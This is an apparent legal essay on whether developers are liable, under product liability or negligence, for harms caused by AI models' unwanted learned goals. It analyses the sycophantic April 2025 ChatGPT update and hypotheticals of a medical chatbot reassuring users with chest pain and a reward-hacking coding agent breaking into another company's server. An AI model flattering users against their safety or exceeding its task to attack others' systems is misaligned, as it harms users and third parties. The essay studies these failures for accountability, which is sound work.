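A developer can compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose a fault garbles part of the compressed file sent to one hospital, and that copy starts giving dangerous advice. An expert can compare the hospital's file with the correct one, number by number. Like a cracked bottle, the hospital's copy is a single faulty unit, so even someone who insists that manufacturing defects affect single units should accept that it has one.

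The result changes if the developer compressed the model exactly as planned and the rounding weakened a safeguard. Every compressed copy would then match the plan, so the dispute would be over the design choice to round so heavily. The result may also change if the hospital fine-tuned its own copy. Tschider lists modification after the product left the maker's control as a common defense, and notes that it may be hard to tell whether the original model or a customer's adaptation introduced a defect.

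Suppose a developer collects scored medical answers, and a software fault reverses the scores in one batch, so training rewards the worst answers in it. The developer's records show which scores it meant to use. This resembles the contaminated materials on Geistfeld's list, and it is the best case for Herbosch's proposal. Every copy of the model is affected, but a bottler that used contaminated sugar in a whole year's soda could not defend itself by saying that all the bottles were equally bad.

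The plaintiff still has to connect the batch to her injury. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this plausible, since a few thousand bad examples changed a model's behavior in unrelated areas. A strict liability claim makes her task somewhat easier because, as Herbosch notes, she must prove that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer's own conduct did. She would first need to learn that the batch existed, though, and the developer holds the records. Tschider suggests that looser rules of evidence would help at this stage by letting plaintiffs use circumstantial proof of a defect to survive early motions to dismiss and obtain the developer's documents.

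The label "manufacturing defect" does not fit data that the developer chose deliberately and later regretted. A developer that trained its model on a health forum full of bad advice, thinking the forum useful, used the data it meant to use. Herbosch's term "poor training data" covers both the forum and the reversed scores, but only the reversed scores depart from the developer's plan.

Suppose a developer trains five models with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and releases the one that happens to have a dangerous tendency. That model looks like a flawed unit because it differs from the other four, but its training followed the recipe exactly, and the recipe allows any seed.

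Factories set tolerances to deal with random variation. If a drawing allows glass between 3.8 and 4.2 millimeters thick, a bottle at 3.5 is defective even if the machine worked normally that day. A training recipe contains no equivalent for the goals a model may acquire, but the developer can write an acceptance limit, for example that the model may give harmful answers to no more than one in 1,000 test questions. If the released model exceeded that limit, the plaintiff can point to a written standard that it failed to meet. Without a limit, she can only compare the model with siblings trained from the same recipe, and those may not exist, because few companies would pay to train a very large model five times. Even if they do exist, the limited evidence so far suggests that they would often share the broad tendency and differ in its strength and in the situations that bring it out.

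If a developer releases a model that gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations, every copy has that rate, because the same weights produce both the good replies and the harmful one, with some randomness added. Even if each reply counts as a unit, the harmful reply is therefore different from one cracked bottle in 10,000, which already has its crack when it leaves the plant.

A plaintiff could argue that the developer distributes a new product every time the model answers. If a court agreed, every reply that caused harm and contradicted the specification would be a manufacturing defect. If one conversation in 10,000 produced such a reply, a service with 100 million conversations a day would give 10,000 defective replies a day, even if it were much safer than any competitor. Some scholars have proposed judging an AI system by its average performance instead of by individual failures,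 and Herbosch similarly writes that occasional errors do not necessarily make a system defective.

An average can hide an unwanted goal, though. Suppose the model gives harmful reassurance about chest pain every time users say they are afraid of hospitals, and only then, and that this happens in one conversation in 10,000. The average would be the same for a model that made the error at random in one conversation in 10,000, but here the cause is a consistent tendency with a trigger. An expert could look for the difference by sending the injured person's exact messages to the model many times and seeing whether the bad reply is rare or routine.

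**The goal in every copy.** The case of the man with chest pain falls here. His copy matches all the others, it was trained on the data the developer chose, and the training followed the recipe. It departs only from the specification, which states an outcome. He can win without proving fault if courts accept a statement of outcomes as a design, but otherwise he has no manufacturing claim.

### Geistfeld's perfection tax

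In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), Geistfeld argues that the 1998 Restatement (often called the Third Restatement) leads to the first of these results, and that this is a mistake. He is the reporter, or principal drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for artificial intelligence, so his view may influence the Institute's recommendations.

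His argument starts with a widespread assumption among lawyers that section 402A of the 1965 Restatement was written for manufacturing defects. The 1998 volume relied on this assumption and defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the manufacturer evidently intended. Virtually all malfunctions of physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the drafters treated malfunctions as departures from intent too. They then dropped the old consumer-expectations test because it seemed redundant.

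The definition works for an airbag. Its manufacturer intends it to inflate under particular physical conditions, such as a certain force of impact. If a passenger is hurt in a weaker crash and the airbag doesn't inflate, it has not malfunctioned, because it did what its maker intended. The passenger can still argue that the threshold was a bad design.

Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures are different because developers typically write them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer therefore evidently intends the safe outcome. Whenever a measure fails to prevent a harm it was meant to prevent, the result contradicts that intent and counts as a malfunction under the 1998 definition. The developer is then strictly liable, even if the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because a developer that adopts a safety measure becomes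 liable whenever the measure is less than perfect.

Suppose two developers have models that give medical advice. One uses no safeguard, and its model injures 100 people a year. The other trains its model never to discourage a person with dangerous symptoms from seeking care, and its model injures ten. Damages are $1 million per injury. The careful developer owes $10 million, because each injury contradicts its stated aim and so counts as a manufacturing defect. The careless developer stated no aim, so its victims must prove a design defect or negligence. If fewer than ten of them succeed, it pays less than the careful developer despite injuring ten times as many people.

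The careless developer still faces some risk of liability, because its victims can cite the competitor's safeguard as a reasonable alternative design. The tax therefore depends partly on how many victims can afford experts and a trial. It also doesn't apply to every safeguard. Some content filters score each message and block those above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and a harmful message scores 0.8, the filter has worked as planned, much as the airbag did in the minor crash. Geistfeld's argument is strongest for safety behavior that the developer trains into the weights, where there is no threshold that would let a harmful result count as working as planned.

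Courts could also avoid penalizing developers that adopt safeguards by refusing to treat a stated goal as a design, for the same reason that applied to the loader. But the man with chest pain would then lose his manufacturing claim too.

### A warranty of ordinary safety

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on Green's research into the section's origins, he argues that it rested on a kind of warranty that the product would perform as safely as consumers expect. Because this warranty belonged to tort law rather than contract law, the injured person did not need to have bought the product from the maker or given notice of a problem, and the maker could not disclaim the warranty. *Greenman* fits this account in one respect, since the court rejected the argument that the plaintiff had given notice of a broken warranty too late.

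Under this theory, a product is defective if it malfunctions, regardless of the maker's blueprint. The jury would decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to remove all risk, so an injury alone does not prove a malfunction, and the perfection tax disappears.

The test gives sensible results for the chest-pain case. If the developer had warned users that the model makes medical mistakes, a user who received one wrong answer from an otherwise reliable model would have met the danger described in the warning. But a user whose model regularly talked people out of seeking help would have a good argument that it was more dangerous than the warning led him to expect. The result would no longer depend on the specification, and the test would distinguish random errors from a persistent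 tendency, which the 1998 definition does not do.

Consumer expectations are an uncertain standard, however. A review in the online law journal Jotwell, discussing an earlier version of Geistfeld's theory, repeats the common complaint that the test relies on "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers". According to the review, Geistfeld would exclude dangers obvious to the user and bring risk-utility analysis into the test for an important class of cases. Herbosch adds that it is hard to say what an ordinary person expects of a system everyone knows is imperfect, and that developers can shape those expectations through the information they provide.

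The theory is harder to apply to people who never used the model. Suppose a coding agent has learned to pursue high test scores by any means, and it breaks into another company's server and destroys its data. That company never bought the model or saw a warning about it. California extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), but, as Ramakrishnan points out, the consumer-expectations test still centers on the buyer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured by a bomb made from fertilizer sued the fertilizer's manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

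The same reasoning could defeat the claim of the company whose data was destroyed. If the agent's users had read a warning that it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, they would expect less of it, and a court that looked only at their expectations would apply the warning to the company, which never saw it. Users may even prefer the more dangerous product. Ramakrishnan's example is that training an openly released model to refuse help with creating a pandemic would also make it less useful for legitimate biological research.

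European law avoids part of this problem because its 1985 directive on product liability refers to the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", whether or not that person is a consumer. The company could therefore say that it was entitled to expect other people's software to stay out of its server. Ramakrishnan thinks that American law could move in this direction more easily than it could make other changes to product liability, though he isn't sure that courts or legislatures want to.

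But Geistfeld's theory relies on warnings to keep developers from being liable for every failure, and a warning cannot lower the expectations of someone who never receives it. If bystanders may expect complete safety, the developer is again liable for every failure. If they must accept some risk, a court has to decide how much. It would probably do so by weighing the agent's risks against its benefits, which would make the claim much like an ordinary design claim under the risk-utility test.

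A developer can warn only about dangers that it knows of or can describe in general terms. The developer of the medical model knew that the model made mistakes, but nobody knew that it had learned to reassure people. Under Geistfeld's theory, this ignorance does not obviously help the developer. Users who expect occasional mistakes do not expect the model to consistently steer them away from a doctor, so they can claim that it malfunctioned, and the developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The theory may be strictest when a model's goals are hidden.

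The developer would naturally respond with a broader warning, for example that the model "may pursue objectives its developers did not intend". If that is adequate, it could defeat almost any claim over an unwanted goal without helping the user avoid harm. Similarly, a bottler that wrote "contents may be dangerous" on every label would not have warned anyone to keep the bottle out of the heat. A court could require the warning to name the particular danger, and the developer would then be strictly liable for every goal it had failed to discover. For the man with chest pain, the outcome would depend on whether "may make medical mistakes" was specific enough to prepare him for a model that had learned to reassure him.

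## Is an unwanted learned goal a design defect?

If a court decides that a model specification is not a blueprint, the man with chest pain has no manufacturing defect claim. He could still argue that the model was dangerous as designed, because the developer's training taught it to reassure people who needed a doctor. He could make this claim even though every copy has the tendency, because a design defect is present in every unit of a product.

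The developer will reply that it never designed this tendency, because its specification forbids the behavior and training produced it anyway. That reply fails if the developer's choices about training count as the design of the model.

### The developer's choices

People at the company chose to train the model on reviewers' scores. They also chose how much weight to give those scores, which tests the model had to pass, and what to put in the system prompt. Nobody decided that the model should tell people with chest pain not to worry, but that tendency followed from those choices. Similarly, chemists pick a molecule for what it cures, and every pill then has a side effect that they didn't pick.

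Lack of intent is no defense to a design claim. The company that made Barker's loader did not want it to tip over either.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that a developer's choices can support a product liability claim. Her examples are cleaning the training data, testing the model and setting hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how much each example changes the weights. She is responding to Bryan Choi, a law professor who would judge AI developers by the rules of professional malpractice. Choi objects that product liability treats an AI system as a finished object and neglects the people who built it. Sharkey replies that courts already look at human decisions in product cases, since many manufacturing defects come from someone's mistake on the production line.

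Sharkey's wider framework comes from the regulation of drugs and medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration requires three phases of trials before it approves a drug, yet some risks appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. Patients' lawsuits then bring out evidence that regulators can use. Sharkey thinks lawsuits could provide similar evidence about AI until regulators know enough to write good rules. In each case, the court would look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She argues that this spares courts from tracing an output through a model's opaque workings. In the chest-pain case, that party is clearly the developer, which could have changed how it used the reviewers' scores, while the man had no way of knowing about them.

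### "Discovered rather than designed"

Ramakrishnan accepts that some parts of an AI system are designed. If a system prompt instructs the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the model endorses a user's delusions, he thinks the user can sensibly blame the design. But he describes pretraining as an automated search by trial and error, in which weights are "discovered rather than designed".

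Ramakrishnan asks what would happen if the system prompt were faultless but the developer had tested too little and released a model with a hidden dangerous tendency. A California jury would have to consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of "an alternative design". He thinks this would either confuse the jurors or be a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. He has a similar worry about monitoring. Suppose software flags suspicious use of a model and employees review the flagged conversations. The number of employees the company needs depends on how good the software is, but the design question covers only the software.

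He concedes that Sharkey's claim about developers' choices is "true enough", but objects that the design question distorts the significance of those choices. A plaintiff can often add a negligence claim, where jurors consider the developer's conduct directly, but jurors hear the same evidence for both claims, and courts often do not allow different verdicts on the two. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing the Chevrolet Blazer if the Blazer's design was not defective. A confusing question about design could therefore cause the plaintiff to lose both claims.

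Both scholars are right about different items on Sharkey's list. Training data, hyperparameters and rewards all shape the weights. Developers choose and adjust rewards deliberately, and a different reward would have produced a different model. Testing reveals what the model is like but does not change it, just as testing a bottle does not thicken its glass. One more test would have left the model's tendency in place unless the developer acted on the result. A plaintiff who says that the developer rewarded the wrong thing therefore has a design claim, but a complaint about too little testing is really about the developer's conduct.

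Ramakrishnan's argument is also strongest for tendencies that come from pretraining. On the persona account of emergent misalignment, for example, later training only brings out a character the model had already picked up, presumably from human text. The developer chose that text too, but it would be hard to identify a reasonable alternative to training on most of the internet.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

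OpenAI has described a case in which a reward its staff chose probably helped produce a trait they did not want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on April 24 and 25. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It aimed to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

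OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and compliance with its Model Spec, and the signals' relative weights shape the models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the handling of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

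OpenAI ran its usual checks before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

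By Sunday, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which mitigated much of the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Suppose the updated model encouraged a user to stop taking his medication that weekend, and he ended up in the hospital. His design claim would be unusually strong. He could challenge the extra reward signal and offer the previous version as the safer design, since it was serving users a few days earlier and OpenAI could restore it in a day. Federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a repair made after the accident as proof of a defect, but that rule wouldn't exclude the previous version, because it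 was available before the update. He could make this claim without arguing that the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, counts as a blueprint.

If the court follows the 1998 Restatement, he would also have to show that the risk was foreseeable. The company's earlier discussions would help him, as would *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary whose author had already warned that training on such ratings would make models sycophantic. His main difficulty would be proving that the update caused his injury, and not the older model's milder sycophancy. A user who received the same advice in March could not point to the previous version as a safer design, because he was using it, and would need to identify another.

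The sycophantic update differs from a feature that a company builds to exploit its users. Sharkey recounts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that plaintiffs in the social media litigation attack features such as endless feeds, which keep loading posts as long as the user scrolls. Engineers write the code for an endless feed, it works as they intended, and the safer design is a feed that stops. In the ChatGPT case, the company wanted to learn from its users' opinions, but the resulting model flattered them.

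Under *Barker*, the jury looks at the condition of the product, so the difference in intent should not decide either design claim. It matters more for punitive damages, which courts reserve for outrageous conduct such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. The difference would shrink if a company kept a trait after discovering it. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but the flattery had probably helped the update do well with trial users. A company that saw the same result, understood the cause and kept the model in service would be in much the same position as one that built an endless feed.

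### Who has to justify the design

Proving a design defect is easy when a safer version is ready to use. Without one, the outcome may depend on which side has to prove what. California's standard jury instruction 1204, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, states the rule from *Barker*. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

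The jury weighs the same five factors as in *Barker*, three of which concern a safer alternative design. Evidence of such a design therefore helps a plaintiff in California, but he can win without it. Under the 1998 Restatement, a plaintiff must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

The table compares how the two rules apply to the man with chest pain, assuming he has proved that the model's design contributed to his heart damage.

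| What the evidence shows | California instruction 1204 | 1998 Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable safer design would have prevented the injury | He probably wins | He probably wins |
| No safer design existed, and the risks outweigh the benefits | He wins | He loses, unless an exception applies |
| No safer design existed, and the benefits outweigh the risks | He loses | He loses |
| Nobody can reliably measure the risks and benefits | He wins | He loses |

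The last row may matter most for unwanted goals. A tendency that appears only under unusual cues is hard to measure, even for the developer. The reason for putting the burden of proof on the maker is that it commands the technical evidence. That is only partly true here, because a developer knows more about its model's training than any user does but may not know about the goal. In California, it would still lose if it could not show that the model's benefits outweighed its risks.

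Few states go as far as California. According to Sharkey, most courts use some form of risk-utility test for designs, but the stricter requirement of a reasonable alternative design has not been widely adopted. Scholars disagree about how to count the states, partly because a court that doesn't formally require an alternative may still expect evidence of one.

### Finding a safer alternative

Suppose the coding agent that learned to pursue high test scores by any means has broken into another company's server, and no known method would have reliably removed that tendency. The server's owner can still propose a safer design. Section 2 covers risks that an alternative design would have "reduced or avoided", so the alternative does not have to make the agent harmless.

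The company might first propose a different reward. Its expert could say the developer should have closed the loopholes in its coding environments, or used inoculation prompting while the agent learned from them. The evidence for such repairs comes mostly from small experiments and shows partial success. For instance, inoculation before post-training cut one model's rate of misaligned answers within its field from 49% to 21%. If the treatment added no new misaligned answers, it prevented 28 of every 49, or about 57%.

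That figure would be just enough in court, because a civil plaintiff normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If the repair had cut the rate only to 30%, it would have prevented 19 of every 49 cases, or about 39%, and her claim could fail even though the repair was cheap and worth making. Ramakrishnan notes that courts sometimes relax this requirement, especially when the evidence of fault is strong. But a rate measured on test questions may not apply to a break-in, and the developer can argue that the hidden tendency would have survived the repair.

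An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, avoids some of this uncertainty. If the agent began attacking other systems only late in training, an expert can run the earlier copy on the same task and see what it does. But that copy may be worse at programming and may make mistakes that the final model doesn't. Car designers face the same kind of problem. In *Self v. General Motors* (1974), which the court discussed in *Barker*, moving a fuel tank might have prevented one explosion while making other, more common accidents more dangerous. The jury would have to compare the earlier copy and the final model as a whole, including the harm that each might do to people who are not in court.

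Without changing the model's weights, the developer could add a program that checks each command before the agent runs it and blocks attempts to enter systems outside the task. This filter is probably the easiest alternative to prove, since the expert can run the agent's actual commands through it to see whether it would have stopped them. The developer would answer that a strict filter also blocks legitimate work. If employees do the checking instead of a program, the proposal is no longer about design, for the reason Ramakrishnan gives.

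Narrowing a release sometimes changes the product's design. An agent that cannot reach the open internet is a different product from one that can, so the company could propose an agent without that access. But restricting the same agent to expert customers does not change it. Ramakrishnan makes this point with the example of a developer that gives a very useful but dangerous model to an obviously incompetent private party when no effective safeguard against misuse exists. He thinks a design claim would be hard to sustain because the fault lies in the decision to hand over the model.

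The company's last option is to argue that the developer should not have released the agent at all. Herbosch's suggestion that courts count a design without AI as an alternative would help, because a human programmer or ordinary software could do some of the agent's work. If courts reject that suggestion, not releasing the agent does not count as an alternative design. In California the company could still win if the developer could not prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the 1998 Restatement it would need an exception to the requirement to show an alternative design.

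### Dangerous products with no safer version

Comment e to section 2, one of the explanations that the American Law Institute publishes with each rule, raises the possibility that a design may be so "manifestly unreasonable", because it has little social value and is very dangerous, that the maker should pay even if nobody can propose a safer version. Its example is a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to injure children. The idea was already controversial while the Restatement was in draft, when *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* urged the Institute to remove it.

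A general-purpose model probably doesn't fall under comment e, because millions of people use it for work and study and a court is unlikely to say that it has little value. The company whose server the agent broke into would do better to describe the product narrowly. Softer pellets are an obvious alternative if the product is a toy gun, but if it is a toy gun that fires hard pellets, it has no alternative and little value. A plaintiff could similarly describe a chatbot that poses as a child's romantic partner as a separate product instead of one use of a valuable model. The coding agent is harder to describe this way, because the persistence that makes it useful may also make it dangerous.

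Suppose the agent saves its customers $50 million a year and causes $80 million in damage to other companies, and nobody knows how to reduce the damage. In California, the developer could not show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the Restatement it would probably win, because a product that saves customers that much is not of low value. The other companies would then bear the $80 million loss.

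Developers would like to rely on comment k to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. It covers products that cannot be made safe with current knowledge but are useful enough to justify selling. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but prevented a disease that was nearly always fatal. A maker that prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable for the unavoidable harm. Courts have applied the comment mainly to medicines. The legal scholar Ausness explains that drugs, vaccines and medical devices receive special treatment because of their high social value.

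The comparison with side effects helps the developer because nobody can yet train a capable model and guarantee that it has no unwanted goals, and the benefits may be large. But the vaccine's danger came with the only known cure. An unwanted goal may be avoidable because it has nothing to do with what makes a model useful, as with the extra reward in the April update. A developer relying on comment k would have to show that no other training method would have given users a comparable model without the tendency. Competing models without it would be strong evidence against the developer.

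Comment k also depends on warnings about known dangers. The makers of the vaccine could describe its side effects to doctors, who could weigh them against the risk of rabies. Under the notes to Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, the state's jury instruction on warnings, the duty to warn about prescription drugs is likewise owed to the physician, not the patient. The man with chest pain had no physician between him and the model. The developer could not have warned one anyway, since it did not know that the model had learned to reassure people.

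### What people expect of an AI agent

A plaintiff who has no alternative design can turn to the consumer-expectations test in states that still use it. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted it in favor of the risk-utility test. California still allows it, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) explains how it works there.

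The judge first decides whether ordinary users can form reasonable minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. If they can, the jury decides whether the product met those expectations. The developer cannot defend itself with expert evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also cannot rely on what scientists knew, because the courts have held that only the consumer's knowledge matters. This is very useful to someone injured by an undiscovered goal, because it does not matter that nobody knew about the goal or knows how to remove it.

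The judge might not allow the consumer expectations test, though. California courts reserve it for cases in which everyday experience shows that a design was unsafe, and a plaintiff cannot invoke it just by saying that he did not expect to be hurt. The test can apply to a complex product, since even a complicated machine can fail in a way that anyone would recognize as unsafe. For example, jurors need no expert to tell them that a medical chatbot should not talk a frightened man out of calling a doctor. But if the chatbot misjudged the interaction between two rare drugs, jurors would not know how often a good chatbot makes such a mistake, and the judge would probably require them to weigh the design's risks and benefits instead.

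Most people have less experience with agents that act on their own, but they can still form some minimum expectations. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program expects it to make mistakes, but not to break into a stranger's computer for the answer. Professional programmers may know more about what agents do. Where only a specialized group uses a product, California courts may allow experts to testify about what that group expects. An expert could then say that programmers know their agents sometimes cheat on tests, but it would be much harder to say that programmers expect agents to commit crimes.

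The company that owns the server did not use the agent. In the fertilizer case, the bombing victims lost because a farmer would have found nothing wrong with the product. The Judicial Council's notes quote a broader rule from *Demara v. The Raymond Corp.* (2017), a California appeals court decision, under which a product's "users" include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. That rule lets the company rely on the consumer expectations test, but it doesn't settle what an ordinary consumer expects an agent to do to other people. A court could assume that reasonable consumers do not expect their tools to attack strangers, which would put the company in much the same position as a user.

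Consumers' expectations may fall as stories about misbehaving agents spread. Under a test based only on expectations, the industry's bad record would then help shield it from liability. The California Supreme Court anticipated this problem in *Barker*, recalling that it had refused to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce the maker's responsibility. Even if ordinary buyers had come to expect that a Shopsmith might throw a piece of wood at them, the court wrote, another person injured like Greenman should not lose. That plaintiff would rely on the risk-utility test, under which meeting expectations is no defense. Geistfeld's theory also depends on expectations, but it avoids part of the problem by allowing risk-utility analysis in some cases.

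### Warnings in a system card

When developers release major new models, they publish system cards that describe the tests they ran and the risks they found. Suppose the coding agent's developer discloses in its card that the agent, in rare cases, tries to enter systems outside its task. The developer may then argue that its customers knew the danger and accepted it.

That argument should fail if a safer design was reasonably available, because under comment l to section 2 a warning is no substitute for one. The California court had reached a similar result in the power mower case, where the unguarded hole was as obvious to the buyer as any printed warning. A developer that could have blocked the break-in with a cheap filter cannot avoid liability by announcing that it did not install one.

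The card matters more if no safer design existed. It could tell customers to run the agent on an isolated machine, which would lower the risk that the jury weighs against the agent's benefits. It could also support a defense under comment k, which requires an adequate warning. For either purpose, it has to reach the people who can act on it, in a form they can use. A sentence on page 90 of a technical document might reach the security team at a bank, but probably not the man with chest pain. The owner of the server has no reason to read the card for an agent that someone else is using.

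A card can also strengthen the plaintiff's case. Liability under the 1998 Restatement covers only foreseeable risks, and a developer that described a tendency in print cannot easily deny foreseeing it. OpenAI had published very little about the April update that anyone could rely on. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to explain known limitations even for small updates.

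A system card describes a model at release, when the developer may not yet have found the unwanted goal. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement adds a duty to warn after the sale about any substantial danger that the seller has discovered or ought to have discovered. Sharkey concludes that developers must keep monitoring a model after they have tested and released it. The duty to warn is easier to meet for a chatbot than for a car, because the company can show every user a notice at their next login. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that the updated model was not behaving as it should. If a court found that the risk was substantial, the company's duty to warn would have started by then, while many users were still using that model.

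## When is an unwanted learned goal a failure of reasonable care?

A design claim is about the model. If the man with chest pain wants to argue that the developer tested too little, ignored a warning or released the model too soon, his claim is for negligence, because it is about what people at the company did. He has to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that negligence law compensates that kind of harm. He does not have to prove that the model is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

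Many scholars of AI liability would prefer a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, because a general duty of reasonable care covers whatever a developer does with a model, from training it to guarding it against theft. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to third parties. For example, attackers may misuse a model that finds software flaws, but defenders can use it to repair their systems. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would have good reason to withhold that ability from everyone.

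A duty of care is easy to establish when someone suffers a physical injury. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), expects courts to find that manufacturers, operators and even users of AI systems owe a general duty to the people those systems might hurt. Courts make exceptions on policy grounds. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employer had no duty to protect a worker's wife from Covid-19 he caught on the job, because of the burden such a duty would put on the community. Ramakrishnan doubts that many courts would make an exception for a developer whose model stole someone's property or encouraged a child to kill himself.

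### Could the developer have foreseen it?

Reasonable care means care against foreseeable risks, so the developer will argue that nobody could have known what its model would learn. A 2025 California statute bars the developer from defending itself by blaming the model's autonomy. But it can still make Rachum-Twaig's argument that designers use machine learning because they cannot predict and program every choice a system will face, so some unpredictability comes with the technology.

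He accepts that a defendant usually has to foresee only the type of harm, not the exact accident. A self-driving car may run a red light for a reason no one can explain, but a collision is still a foreseeable type of harm. He expects more advanced systems to cause types of harm that nobody foresaw. A court could treat everything such a system does as foreseeable because it is capable of almost anything, but foreseeability would then no longer limit liability, and developers would pay for harms they could not have avoided.

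Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, starts from the same uncertainty and reaches the opposite conclusion. She distinguishes misuse and ordinary malfunctions from alignment failures, in which an AI system has goals other than those people gave it. She argues that experts constantly warn about alignment failures, even though it is extremely hard to predict which one will occur. She would have courts define the risk in general terms, because companies know the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. Otherwise, every developer could use the alignment problem as a defense.

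Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes it. "The model will talk this man out of calling a doctor tonight" is too narrow, since nobody foresees accidents in such detail. "The model may do something harmful" is too broad for a developer to know what to check. "A model trained on people's ratings may learn to please them at the expense of their safety" is more useful, because a developer can test for it. That risk became much easier to foresee after OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025.

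Rachum-Twaig wrote in 2020, and one of his main examples was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter in 2016. Since then, researchers have documented reward hacking and emergent misalignment in many models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California now requires the largest developers to publish how they would reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision. A developer that has published such a plan will struggle to argue that it could not foresee a break-in. Rachum-Twaig's argument is still strong for kinds of goals that nobody has reported, and for models released before the evidence appeared.

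Even under a broad description of the risk, the developer is liable only for harm that results from the risk that made its conduct careless. For example, skipping tests for flattery would not make a developer liable for stalking if its model revealed a user's home address to the stalker.

### What careful developers do

Some tests take so little effort that a developer could hardly justify skipping them. In OpenAI's experiments, 44 general questions were enough to expose emergent misalignment. A developer should also test for any particular risk it knows about. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before the 2025 update but had no release test for it, and a plaintiff would make that omission central to a negligence case. A developer may have taken reasonable care if it ran general tests, built cases in which the intended goal conflicted with a likely wrong one, and still missed a tendency that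 appears only with an unusual cue.

Care also includes responding to signs of trouble. OpenAI's expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off, and the company might have learned why if it had delayed the release by a few days. The same applies after release, when users' complaints may be the first evidence of an unwanted goal.

Rachum-Twaig would give developers fixed duties to monitor their systems, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching what they have sold. Courts would presume negligence if a company failed in these duties. Otherwise, the plaintiff would have to prove negligence in the usual way. OpenAI could probably show that it met this standard in 2025, since it changed the system prompt within days and restored the previous version of the model soon afterwards. A developer that had published its weights could not, because it cannot switch off or repair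 copies that others have downloaded. The proposal would therefore discourage the open release of even harmless models.

### Holding a model back

Suppose a developer did everything possible to find and remove unwanted goals but knew that some might remain. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, argues that negligence law fails here because it covers the precautions a person takes during an activity, not the decision to engage in it. For example, a truck driver who takes a longer road for the view exposes more pedestrians to danger, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent if he drove well. Weil concludes that courts cannot fault a developer for "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

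Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from warning about a danger, through a stronger warning, to not selling the drug at all. Ramakrishnan adds that although people tolerate scenic drives, they do not tolerate the release of a potentially dangerous AI system just because its behavior is hard to predict. Jurors who receive only broad instructions about reasonable care are unlikely to excuse a developer for that reason either.

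Developers sometimes hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model because of what it would enable hackers to do. If a developer's internal tests showed, shortly before release, that a new agent did not reliably stay within its task, the problem would be closer to an unwanted learned goal, although the behavior alone would not show that a goal caused it.

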